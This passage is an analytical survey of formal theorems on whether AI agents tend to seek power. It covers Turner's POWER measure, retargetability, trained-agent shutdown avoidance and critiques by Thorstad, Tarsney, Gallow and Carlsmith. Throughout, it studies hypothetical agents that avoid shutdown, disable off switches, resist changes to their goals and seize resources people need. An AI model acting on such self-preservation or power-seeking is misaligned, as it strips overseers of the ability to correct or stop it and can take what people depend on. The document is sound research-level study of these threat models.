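To prove that power is useful for most goals, we need exact definitions of power, goals and "most". In 2021, Turner and colleagues offered a set of definitions for agents that maximise a reward perfectly. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their model contains only one agent, so it can't show whether that agent's power comes at anyone else's expense.

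### States, rewards and POWER

The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and its next state depends only on that action, its current state and sometimes chance. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen.

A reward function represents the agent's final goal. It gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. The agent may care less about later rewards, so the model includes a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as one now. If γ is close to 1, the agent is very patient.

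The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting from state s. Turner and colleagues average it over many reward functions to define a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for state s, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of later rewards into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

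Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and going to a hub. If it shuts down, it stays shut down forever. From the hub, it has to move to one of three other states and stay there forever. Each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

If the reward for shutdown is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the total after shutting down is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. Subtracting the reward for the first step leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The POWER of shutdown is therefore its average reward, 1/2. At the hub, the agent can pick the best of three final states. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four parts with the same average length, so the highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average. The hub therefore has a POWER of 3/4.

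A patient agent will spend almost all its time in a final state, so it heads for the one with the highest reward. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best. Three quarters of reward functions therefore favour the hub, and one quarter favour shutdown.

For an agent in that last quarter, the hub's extra options are worth nothing. If shutdown brings a reward of 0.9 and the other final states bring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the agent gives up POWER by shutting down but gets the highest reward available. Much like Levinstein and Rushing's "goal agnostic" power, POWER measures how well placed an agent looks to someone who doesn't know its goal, rather than how useful an option is to a particular agent.

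The result also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.7 per step, the hub 0.1 and the best state beyond the hub 0.9. If γ is 0.99, going to the hub is worth about 0.89 per step, which beats shutdown. If γ is 0.5, it is worth only 0.5, so shutdown is better. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the hub itself, and each would be better for half of all reward functions.

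Even an agent that goes to the hub loses POWER. A patient agent starts with a POWER of 4/5, because it can still reach all four final states. Its POWER falls to 3/4 at the hub and to 1/2 in whichever final state it chooses. In this theory, an action seeks POWER if it leads to more POWER than the alternative, so an agent can seek POWER while losing some. Turner's informal account of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, compares this with money, which people gain in order to spend.

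### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of three quarters depends on every final state being equally likely to have the highest reward. Real goals are not spread so evenly, and if we averaged only over goals that reward shutdown, shutdown would have the most POWER. Early versions of the theory needed this kind of assumption, but Turner and colleagues later replaced it with a method of counting.

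The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four final states, one to each, in 24 ways. The 10 goes to shutdown in six of these and to a state beyond the hub in the other 18, so a patient agent prefers the hub in three quarters of the arrangements. Any four different rewards give the same result.

This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". They start with any reward function and consider every way of swapping its rewards between states. Most reward functions favour one option over another if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the other. (They do the same with probability distributions over reward functions, to allow for an observer who is unsure of the agent's goal.)

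The two main theorems concern "copies" of sets of possible futures. One state's possible futures contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels on some states makes the second set part of the first.

1. **More options bring more POWER.** If the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
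2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can't reach either set in some other way, then most reward functions favour the action with more options.

Both theorems hold for every discount rate. An example shows why the second is true. A robot can take a left-hand corridor to a single room or a right-hand corridor to a choice of three rooms. The corridors are equally long, and the robot must stay in the room it enters.

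If an arrangement of rewards makes going left better, we can swap the rewards of the two corridors, and swap the reward of the left-hand room with that of one room on the right. The robot can then get on the right the rewards it used to get on the left, and it still has two other rooms to choose from. Going left now gives it only rewards it could previously get by going right, which were worse, so going right is better after the swap. This swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so at least as many arrangements favour going right as going left.

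The choice between shutdown and the hub doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the agent reaches shutdown in one step and the other final states in two. Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximise long-run average reward, which such delays don't affect. If such an agent can reach at least three final states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Models usually represent shutdown as one final state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

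A robot that tends not to end up in the middle of a room may still pause there on its way to somewhere else. But it can't leave shutdown, so avoiding shutdown as a final state means avoiding it altogether.

The same reasoning applies to games. In one position from a version of tic-tac-toe, five moves would each end the game at once, and a sixth move would leave five other endings possible. If the endings have random rewards, the sixth move is best for half of all patient agents, and each of the other moves is best for a tenth.

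### When more POWER is a detour

The theorems don't show that agents tend to choose whatever gives them the most POWER. Turner suggested something like this in an earlier post, until Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with his interpretation. He explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), using an example that Shah suggested.

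A student can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. After trade school, she can still go to college. Suppose she is patient and only the careers bring rewards, each a random number between 0 and 1. College lets her choose the better of two careers, so its POWER is 2/3. Trade school lets her choose the best of all three, so its POWER is 3/4.

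Yet two thirds of the time, her best career is one of the two that require college. She then goes straight to college, because trade school would delay her. Trade school is the best choice for only a third of goals, even though it has more POWER.

This can happen because POWER is an average of how well the student could do, while the count depends only on which choice is best for each goal. For a patient student, trade school is never much worse than college and is sometimes much better, so it has a high average. But it is slightly worse than college for two thirds of goals, so it is the best choice for fewer goals.

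Turner wrote that this example rules out a simple theorem that agents seek the states with the most power. We also need to know where an agent starts and what it can do. For instance, someone who has to reach a random place on Earth should probably drive to an airport first, but not if she has a private jet that can take off from anywhere. In the student's case, the problem arises because one choice leads to the other. If trade school and college each ruled out the other, trade school would no longer have more POWER. When choices exclude each other in this way, agents that care about the long run tend to favour the one that leads to more final states, which also tends to have more POWER.

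### Agents that don't find the best plan

The POWER measure assumes that an agent always finds the best plan available. One plan available to you is to buy the ticket that will win the lottery, but as Turner and colleagues point out, it would be strange to say that you have the power to win.

One proposal is to measure POWER by the plans that an agent actually knows. Suppose one room has two unlocked doors, and another has one unlocked door and two safes whose codes the agent doesn't know. Opening any of these leads to an outcome with a random reward. An agent with all the codes would have a POWER of 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. Without them, its POWER in the second room is only 1/2. An agent can therefore gain power just by learning.

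Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents at all. Suppose Pac-Man can die by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. If we assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible way, a Pac-Man that maximises reward behaves like this:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen |
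|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four cases and dies in two. In each case where he dies, swapping the reward for death with the reward for either fruit would make him survive.

Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changes like these redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. If every setting that leads to A can be changed in n ways to lead to B, and no two changes produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The settings don't have to be rewards. A program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1 would keep Pac-Man alive in five of its six settings, although it isn't pursuing a goal.

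The theorem also applies to agents that learn by trial and error and to agents that choose at random. Even an agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest reward would avoid the ghost in four of the six cases. Pac-Man survives under most settings because most of the outcomes involve survival, whether or not survival helps him get anything he wants. Omohundro gave a different reason to expect survival, which is that it is useful.

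The result also depends on what the settings apply to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If it chooses its first move by comparing rewards for the five moves, it will die under four fifths of the arrangements. If it instead compares rewards for what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, it will climb down the ladder under most arrangements, because it can bring about many more screens by staying alive.

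Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning methods to produce more retargetable agents. A well-known method from 2015 couldn't train an agent to leave the first room of the game, so no change in the rewards could send its agents elsewhere. A newer method, Go-Explore, can explore the whole level, so changing the rewards can send its agents to many places. If this is right, early agents may have seemed safe only because they weren't capable enough to resist shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli say this doesn't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. For example, an agent's goals might match human interests, or its decisions might not be retargetable.

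### Agents that have been through training

Developers train an agent until it behaves well, rather than giving it a randomly shuffled reward. This training rules out many of the goals the agent might have had. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the remaining goals still give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

They assume that the agent learns some goal that fits everything it did in training, but several goals may fit. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to want the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

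Suppose a trained agent enters a situation it has never encountered and can either shut down or carry on. In this model, shutdown ends everything, so the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once. It can return repeatedly to some of the other states. Let n be the number of these states for which the agent is patient enough that repeated visits count for more than a single visit.

If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any of these n states. Swap it with the reward for one of them, and the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it prefers to carry on. The swap also leaves its behaviour in training unchanged, because it never visited any of these states. For every goal that accepts shutdown, there are therefore at least n that avoid it, and the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least:

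n/(n + 1)

With three such states, at least 75% of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. With 99, at least 99% do.

This result comes closer to real AI systems than the earlier ones, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal that fits its training must be equally likely. It must be patient, its rewards can't be negative, and it must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The shutdown state must also be new to it. If the agent had met that state in training, swapping the state's reward could change how the agent behaved in training, and the proof would fail. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

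The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every possibility is equally likely, which is a guess about how training works. For example, an agent that has learned to stop when people ask it to might or might not carry that habit into new situations.

### Taking resources from places an agent doesn't care about

An older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), treats power as control of resources and doesn't use POWER or swapped rewards. The model divides the universe into regions. An agent has a stock of resources, such as energy, materials or technology, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. The agent tries to bring about the final state of the universe that it values most, where the value of that state is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region.

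Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips are in its factory. People live in a nearby valley, which the agent could cover with solar panels using 5 units of spare energy. The panels would eventually return the 5 units and produce 3 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch", because it needs resources for a while but doesn't use them up.

The theorems prove that an agent indifferent to the valley loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there with resources it wasn't using. If it can use the 3 extra units to make more paperclips, it will prefer to build the panels. It would trade with the people in the valley only while trading gained it more than taking what they had. Even an agent that cared about the valley might interfere with it, if it valued the extra paperclips more than it minded the damage.

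The mathematics is simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. Their conclusion is closer to the danger people worry about than a result about keeping options open, since an agent could take resources that people need. But it follows largely from the assumption that the agent doesn't care about the valley. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that such a model concerns how an agent weighs some things against others, which people could already argue about without a theorem.

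### From counting goals to predicting agents

Thorstad raises three challenges to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorems don't prove what the argument for catastrophe requires, which is that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. They show only that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that wants to save the whales might also put itself in a better position to achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

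Turner and colleagues would accept much of this, since they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their defenders can still reply that avoiding shutdown matters in its own right. An agent that disables its off switch takes away the simplest remedy for misbehaviour, and it might then have to do more to stop people from restoring the switch. How much more depends on what people do and what the agent can do, which the model leaves out. The theorems therefore support one step of the argument for catastrophe, and Thorstad is right that they don't establish the rest.

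His next challenge is that developers could easily remove the threat. They could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland could move freely between states, perhaps by counting different numbers of sheep, but could never leave. If 97 Dreamland states replaced the one shutdown state in the earlier example, they would make up 97 of the 100 states where a patient agent could settle. By the same counting argument, 97% of reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland.

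If this conclusion is right, developers can make agents harmless just by giving them a Dreamland. We could reject it because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and counting 41, but then we would no longer be treating every state as a separate option. In that case, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from a model that represents it as a single state.

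The most promising solution is to count differences that goals are likely to be about. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their work on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they reward an agent for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds, then swap the values of the items rather than the rewards of individual screens. If Dreamland contains none of these items, adding a thousand more dream states wouldn't make it more attractive, but adding a room with swords to the rest of the temple could make the rest of the temple more attractive.

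This answers the example, but deciding which features matter requires assumptions about what agents want. Tarsney makes the related point that theorems of this kind give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a very wide range of goals if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or its environment.

Thorstad's remaining challenge, and the most serious, is that an agent acts on its own rewards, so what it would do if they were swapped doesn't affect its behaviour. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the ways of swapping these values among the four options make some crime the best choice. Yet this gives us no reason to expect him to commit one. Adding more crimes would raise the proportion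 without making him any more dangerous.

The swaps would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad's upbringing made that very unlikely for him, and he thinks a superintelligent system with reasonably good training would also learn that disempowering people is worse than shutting down. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

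Krakovna and Kramar's theorem offers the best reply. Training directly shapes what an agent does only in the situations it meets, so its values in new situations may be less settled than Thorstad's view of robbery. But someone who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't decide at random whether to rob the first old man he meets. He applies what he has learned, because the cases are alike in ways that matter to him. We can learn much about an AI system from the theorem only if the system's values in new situations are closer to random than his. Whether they are depends on how training generalises, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

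### Turner's later view

Turner himself came to doubt that the original theorems matter in practice. In May 2023 he added a note to his informal account, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it treats rewards. The 2021 theorems assume that an agent tries to maximise its reward function, but developers use rewards during training to adjust how a neural network behaves. The resulting network needn't be trying to get rewards, just as a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may go on sitting when there are none.

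According to Turner's note, his work with Tadepalli treats rewards more realistically. In that work, a reward function can be a setting that developers feed into a training process, whatever the trained agent ends up wanting. The theorem requires only that changing this setting changes which outcomes the agent brings about. This avoids the mistake about rewards, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's last challenge. Developers don't choose settings at random, so a result about most settings may not apply to the few they use.

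In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would threaten humanity's existence on their own initiative. He still worried about people using AI systems to do harm. He also feared that competition would push companies to automate economic decisions, and that power and wealth would concentrate in opaque systems and the people who own them.

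He also worried that people would turn language models into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. Such an agent gets its long-term goal from its user, so Omohundro's reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown applies without any theorem about random rewards.

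## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

An observer may have to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only agents that add up rewards over time. Tarsney looks for results that hold for any final goals and any finite series of choices and chance events. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. One agent can gain such power without another losing any.

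### Decision trees and lotteries

Suppose a town will turn an empty plot into a park, a library or a car park. We don't know which one Nia, a new resident, wants. If she does nothing, the park has a 50% chance, the library 30% and the car park 20%. Decision theorists call such a list of probabilities a lottery.

Nia faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on her choices, others depend on chance, and every path ends in one of the three outcomes. A strategy specifies what she would do at each choice, and it produces a lottery over those outcomes. Her power depends on the set of all lotteries her strategies could produce. If she can get two lotteries, she can also get any mixture of them by choosing between them at random.

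Tarsney assumes that Nia maximises expected utility, so she judges a position in the tree by the best lottery she can get from it. Her utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. Since we don't know these numbers, he treats them as randomly generated, under three conditions:

1. **Symmetry.** Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. Nia is as likely to value the park at 1 and the car park at 0 as the other way round.
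2. **Regularity.** Every range of utility functions has some chance of containing hers, however small.
3. **Non-uniformity.** There is no chance that she values all outcomes equally, because she would then have no goal.

He doesn't assume that high utilities are as common as low ones, or that her utilities for different outcomes are independent of each other.

Suppose that Nia must choose between two positions, one of which gives her more power by some definition, and that she picks at random if she is indifferent. Power of that kind is weakly convergent if she is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, strictly convergent if she is more likely to choose it than the other, and absolutely convergent if she is certain to choose it. In each case, this must be true for every way of generating her utilities that meets the three conditions.

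### Four definitions of power

Tarsney proposes four ways to say that one position gives an agent more power than another:

| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, and every small change to those lotteries | Absolute |
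| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after we swap some of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after we swap some of the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose Nia can join a library campaign without giving anything up. As a member, she can keep quiet, which leaves the chances as they were, or speak up, which changes them to 30% for the park, 60% for the library and 10% for the car park. By the inclusion definition, she has more power as a member because she can still get the old lottery and can now get others too.

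If she wants only the library, joining raises her expected utility from 0.3 to 0.6. If she wants only the park, she would keep quiet anyway, so she is indifferent. Joining is better for some goals and worse for none, so she is more likely to join than not.

The general proof is similar. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. The lotteries available from the weaker position form a region without dents, because the agent can mix them. If the stronger position adds a lottery outside this region, we can draw a straight line between the new point and the region. Some utility function increases as we cross the line toward the new point, so it ranks the new lottery above everything the weaker position offers. Utility functions close to it do the same, and regularity means the agent has some chance of having one of them.

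A seat on the town council would give Nia more power than joining the campaign. Suppose it lets her move up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, so that the old lottery lies in the interior of the new set. Whatever Nia wants, she prefers some outcome to another, so she can gain by moving probability from the worse one to the better one. She is therefore certain to choose the seat if she gives up nothing to take it. Money or computing power might give an agent this kind of power, if it helps with every goal the agent might have.

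Few real choices fit these two definitions, because most options gain some possibilities and lose others. Suppose Nia can work for the town's parks department or its library service. The parks job would give chances of 1/2 for the park, 1/3 for the library and 1/6 for the car park. The library job would let her choose between two lotteries:

- 1/3 for the park, 1/2 for the library and 1/6 for the car park
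- 1/6 for the park, 2/3 for the library and 1/6 for the car park

Neither job includes the other's lotteries. But if we swap the park and the library, the parks job's only lottery becomes one of the two that the library job offers. The library job therefore gives her more power under permuted inclusion, but she is no more likely to take it than the parks job. She will take the parks job if she prefers the park to the library and the library job if she prefers the library, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery improves the library job only for people who would have taken it anyway.

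Permuted interiority requires the extra options to be more useful. Suppose the parks job now gives a fixed lottery of 60% for the park and 20% for each of the others. The library job starts with 60% for the library and 20% for each of the others, but also lets Nia move up to five percentage points between any two outcomes. If she prefers the library to the park, she takes the library job. She may take it even if she slightly prefers the park. For example, if she values the park at 1, the library at 0.95 and the car park at 0, the parks job is worth 0.79 to her and the library job 0.82, because she can move five points from the car park to the park. She is therefore more likely than not to take the library job, but she would refuse it if she wanted only the park.

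### Two agents that no ranking can fit

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every position so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions.

Suppose Nia can have either a veto or a push. The veto lets her rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The push raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each. Her choice depends on how many outcomes she likes:

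| What she likes | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes equally, and not the third | 1 | 4/5 |
| Only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Nia takes the veto if she is easy to please, because it protects her against the one bad outcome, and the push if she is hard to please, because it makes the one good outcome more likely. The three conditions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. One way of generating utilities meets all three and makes Nia almost certain to take the veto, while another also meets them and makes her almost certain to take the push. Any ranking of the veto and the push by power is therefore wrong for one of these ways of generating her utilities.

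For example, we might measure power by taking the highest probability an agent can give each outcome or pair of outcomes, then averaging these probabilities. The veto would score 0.75 and the push 0.7, but a hard-to-please agent would still take the push. Turner and colleagues' POWER gives every state a score, but only because they first specify how likely each reward function is.

We can predict Nia's choice by adding an assumption of this kind about what she wants. Let her favourite outcome be worth 1, her least favourite 0, and the remaining one x. The veto is worth (1 + x)/2 and the push 3/5 + x/5, so she takes the veto if x is greater than 1/3. If we assume that every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely, she takes the veto two thirds of the time.

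### When almost everything is within reach

The prediction becomes firmer if one option is close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no position can be better for it.

Suppose the push could raise the probability of one outcome to 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The push would then be worth 0.98 + 0.01x to Nia, and she would take the veto only if x were greater than about 0.98, meaning that she liked her second choice almost as much as her first. Even then, the veto would be worth at most 0.01 more to her. We can therefore predict that she would choose the push while knowing very little about what she wants.

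Near-absolute power should therefore tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects without it and for those that would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. He also expects his results to be much less informative in a world like the present one, with many strong parties. Even the most powerful people today cannot get anything close to absolute power. Trying to gain more is often risky and can rule out other things they want, such as a quiet private life. Their options are more like the original veto and push, which suit different goals, so knowing which option gives an agent more power isn't enough to predict its choice.

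The same goals could lead to different behaviour in different circumstances. An AI agent that showed no interest in power while it could gain only a little might still take near-absolute power if it had a good chance of getting it.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what we could predict about her choices if we knew nothing about her desires. Sia assigns a value to every way the whole world might go, including her own actions. She may value a world where she gets a park by joining the council differently from one where she gets the same park by staying at home. Gallow calls a choice between such worlds a "grand world" decision. He thinks real agents face decisions like this, since an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to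 seize people's resources.

He assumes that all worlds have the same value on average, and that each is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as worse by that amount. He also assumes that we learn nothing about Sia's desire for one world from her desire for another. For every possible Sia, there is then an equally likely opposite, with her likes and dislikes reversed. If one prefers plan A to plan B, the other prefers B to A. Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of two plans, even if one involves seizing a government and the other involves gardening.

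But when Sia has three or more plans, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three such biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one of three acts. Two have certain results, and the third is a coin toss between two other worlds. The value of the coin toss is an average of two random values, so it is less likely than the value of a certain result to be very high or very low. If her desires follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, each certain act is best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. In general, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss.

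Sia also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, the first has a 20% chance of being her favourite, so she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

Finally, Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between tea and coffee, or take a pill that will make her choose tea. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible worlds, so if each world is equally likely to be her favourite, she refuses the pill two thirds of the time. This bias arises because she judges the pill by her present desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires her to keep her desires, but the bias doesn't depend on such a requirement.

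### Why these biases may not lead to power-seeking

Gallow accepts that these biases give some support to the idea of instrumental convergence, and he thinks the desire to keep one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he denies that the biases amount to seeking resources, technology or power. A new technology or a more powerful mind may have unpredictable effects, so a bias against leaving things to chance might discourage Sia from seeking them. The outcome of a plan to eliminate humanity might also be unpredictable, because it would depend on how people fought back.

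Sia's bias towards acts that may lead to more choices differs from a desire to survive, because it can favour acts that make her more likely to die. Suppose she can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with staying safe, since she could stop after one round, two rounds or any later round. Gallow concludes that a Sia who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it would be much more likely to play than to stay safe.

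Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. The warning is fair, but a small probability can matter when the harm would be enormous. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to know how often such an agent would seek power when it had little chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. Neither he nor Gallow calculates this.

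### Power and birthday candles

Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is useful to every agent. But birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires giving nothing up, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will carry them around. If power instead means having more options, Gallow doubts that it is always useful, because more options take longer to consider and people who have fewer may resent those who have more.

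Tarsney replies that his results for inclusion and interiority are simple but useful. His definitions don't refer to the agent's own goals, so we can say that a position gives Nia more power without knowing what she wants. The results also imply that she may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose she values the park at 1, the library at 0.5 and the car park at 0. Her prospects are worth 0.65 to her at home and 0.7 on the council, so she would run for the council even if there were up to about a 7% chance that running would guarantee a car park.

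Tarsney adds that the results cover several of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. Ceasing to exist leaves an agent with only one lottery, which it could usually also get by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Extra resources may expand the set in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this claim is more idealised, since few resources help with everything.

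The reply succeeds against the charge of triviality. Nobody can show that candles help with every goal in this way, since an agent with no use for them would gain nothing from them. But Gallow can still say that an agent's willingness to take risks for power tells us little until we know how much risk it would accept. If the risk in Nia's case were 10%, she would stay at home. The results guarantee that an agent will accept some risk to get more power in the interiority sense, but not that it will accept the risks of trying to overpower humanity.

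### Where the two disagree

The two philosophers reach different conclusions partly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that Nia cares only about what happens to the plot. She can get the old lottery whether or not she joins the council, so the seat can't make her worse off. Gallow treats being a councillor as part of the outcome, and Nia might dislike it. No two options then share any outcomes, so one can never include everything the other offers.

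Gallow proves that an agent with n plans has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one, which limits how certain a prediction can be. If Nia could either stay at home or do one of two things on the council, she would have at least a 25% chance of staying at home. Many more options on the council could make her much more likely to join, but never certain to.

Tarsney accepts that if agents can care about their own actions as well as the results, no kind of power is absolutely convergent, because an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it would never do it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it. These possibilities might cancel out, leaving the agent more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

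They also disagree about how the agent's desires for different outcomes are related. Gallow's assumption that these desires are independent drew objections when he posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on an online forum. One commenter pointed out that agents should value similar worlds similarly. Another, Jeremy Gillen, argued that most agents with random goals would improve technology or gather resources early on, because this would give them more control over the world later.

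Gallow replied that there would be two opposing biases in such a case. More plans might begin with steps like these, but their results might be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. Gillen answered that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. Two complete plans might be equally likely to be the better one even if almost all of the best plans began with the same step, such as improving technology. He thought this could happen even if everything were predictable and improving technology didn't add any further actions.

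We can see why with a dial that starts at 0. On the first day, Sia can turn it up one notch, turn it down one notch or build a tool. On the second day, she can turn it up or down, by ten notches if she built the tool and by one if she didn't. This gives her six plans, two for each first step. If she values each plan independently, and each is equally likely to be the best, she builds the tool a third of the time, so there is no bias towards it.

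Now suppose she cares only about where the dial ends up, and values nearby positions almost equally. Without the tool she can reach −2, 0 or 2, which are nearly the same to her. With it she can reach −10 or 10. If her favourite is equally likely to be −10, 10 or somewhere near 0, she builds the tool about two thirds of the time. Gillen's objection is therefore strong for goals of this kind, such as wanting a certain temperature or a certain number of paperclips. Gallow's Russian roulette example has the same weakness, because it treats surviving one round and surviving two as unrelated results, although Sia might live the same life after either.

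Tarsney's symmetry condition is open to a similar objection. It lets us swap the values of any outcomes, so we can't assume that Sia will value 0 more like 2 than like 10. But his results for inclusion and interiority don't depend on symmetry, so they would still hold if similar outcomes had similar values. The results that do depend on it might not.

Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that we can't predict dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about an agent's nature and motivations. Tarsney's work supports much of this, except when an agent could gain nearly absolute power without giving up too much. Neither Tarsney nor Gallow claims that real AI systems will have random goals. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing, and an observer who knows the task can use that to predict what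 the agent will do.

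## When does taking power serve an agent better than cooperating?

An agent that would benefit from more power may still do better by cooperating, because an attempt to take power might fail and cooperating might already get the agent most of what it wants. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left this choice too vague, and he sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to take power from people. He counts resources, freedom, influence and protection from modification as power. He is concerned about systems that gain or keep power in harmful ways that people didn't intend, which he calls "going rogue".

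### Agency, motivation and incentives

The first of Carlsmith's three sets of conditions concerns agency. The system must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its plans must determine what it does. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The system must also stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. And it must think of taking power. Most employees have never considered embezzling money, and they would reject the idea if it occurred to them. It is less reassuring if a man without a conscience has never thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, because he might do it once he thought of it.

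The second set concerns motivation. The system must care at least a little about how its actions affect the world, and far enough into the future for the power to be useful.

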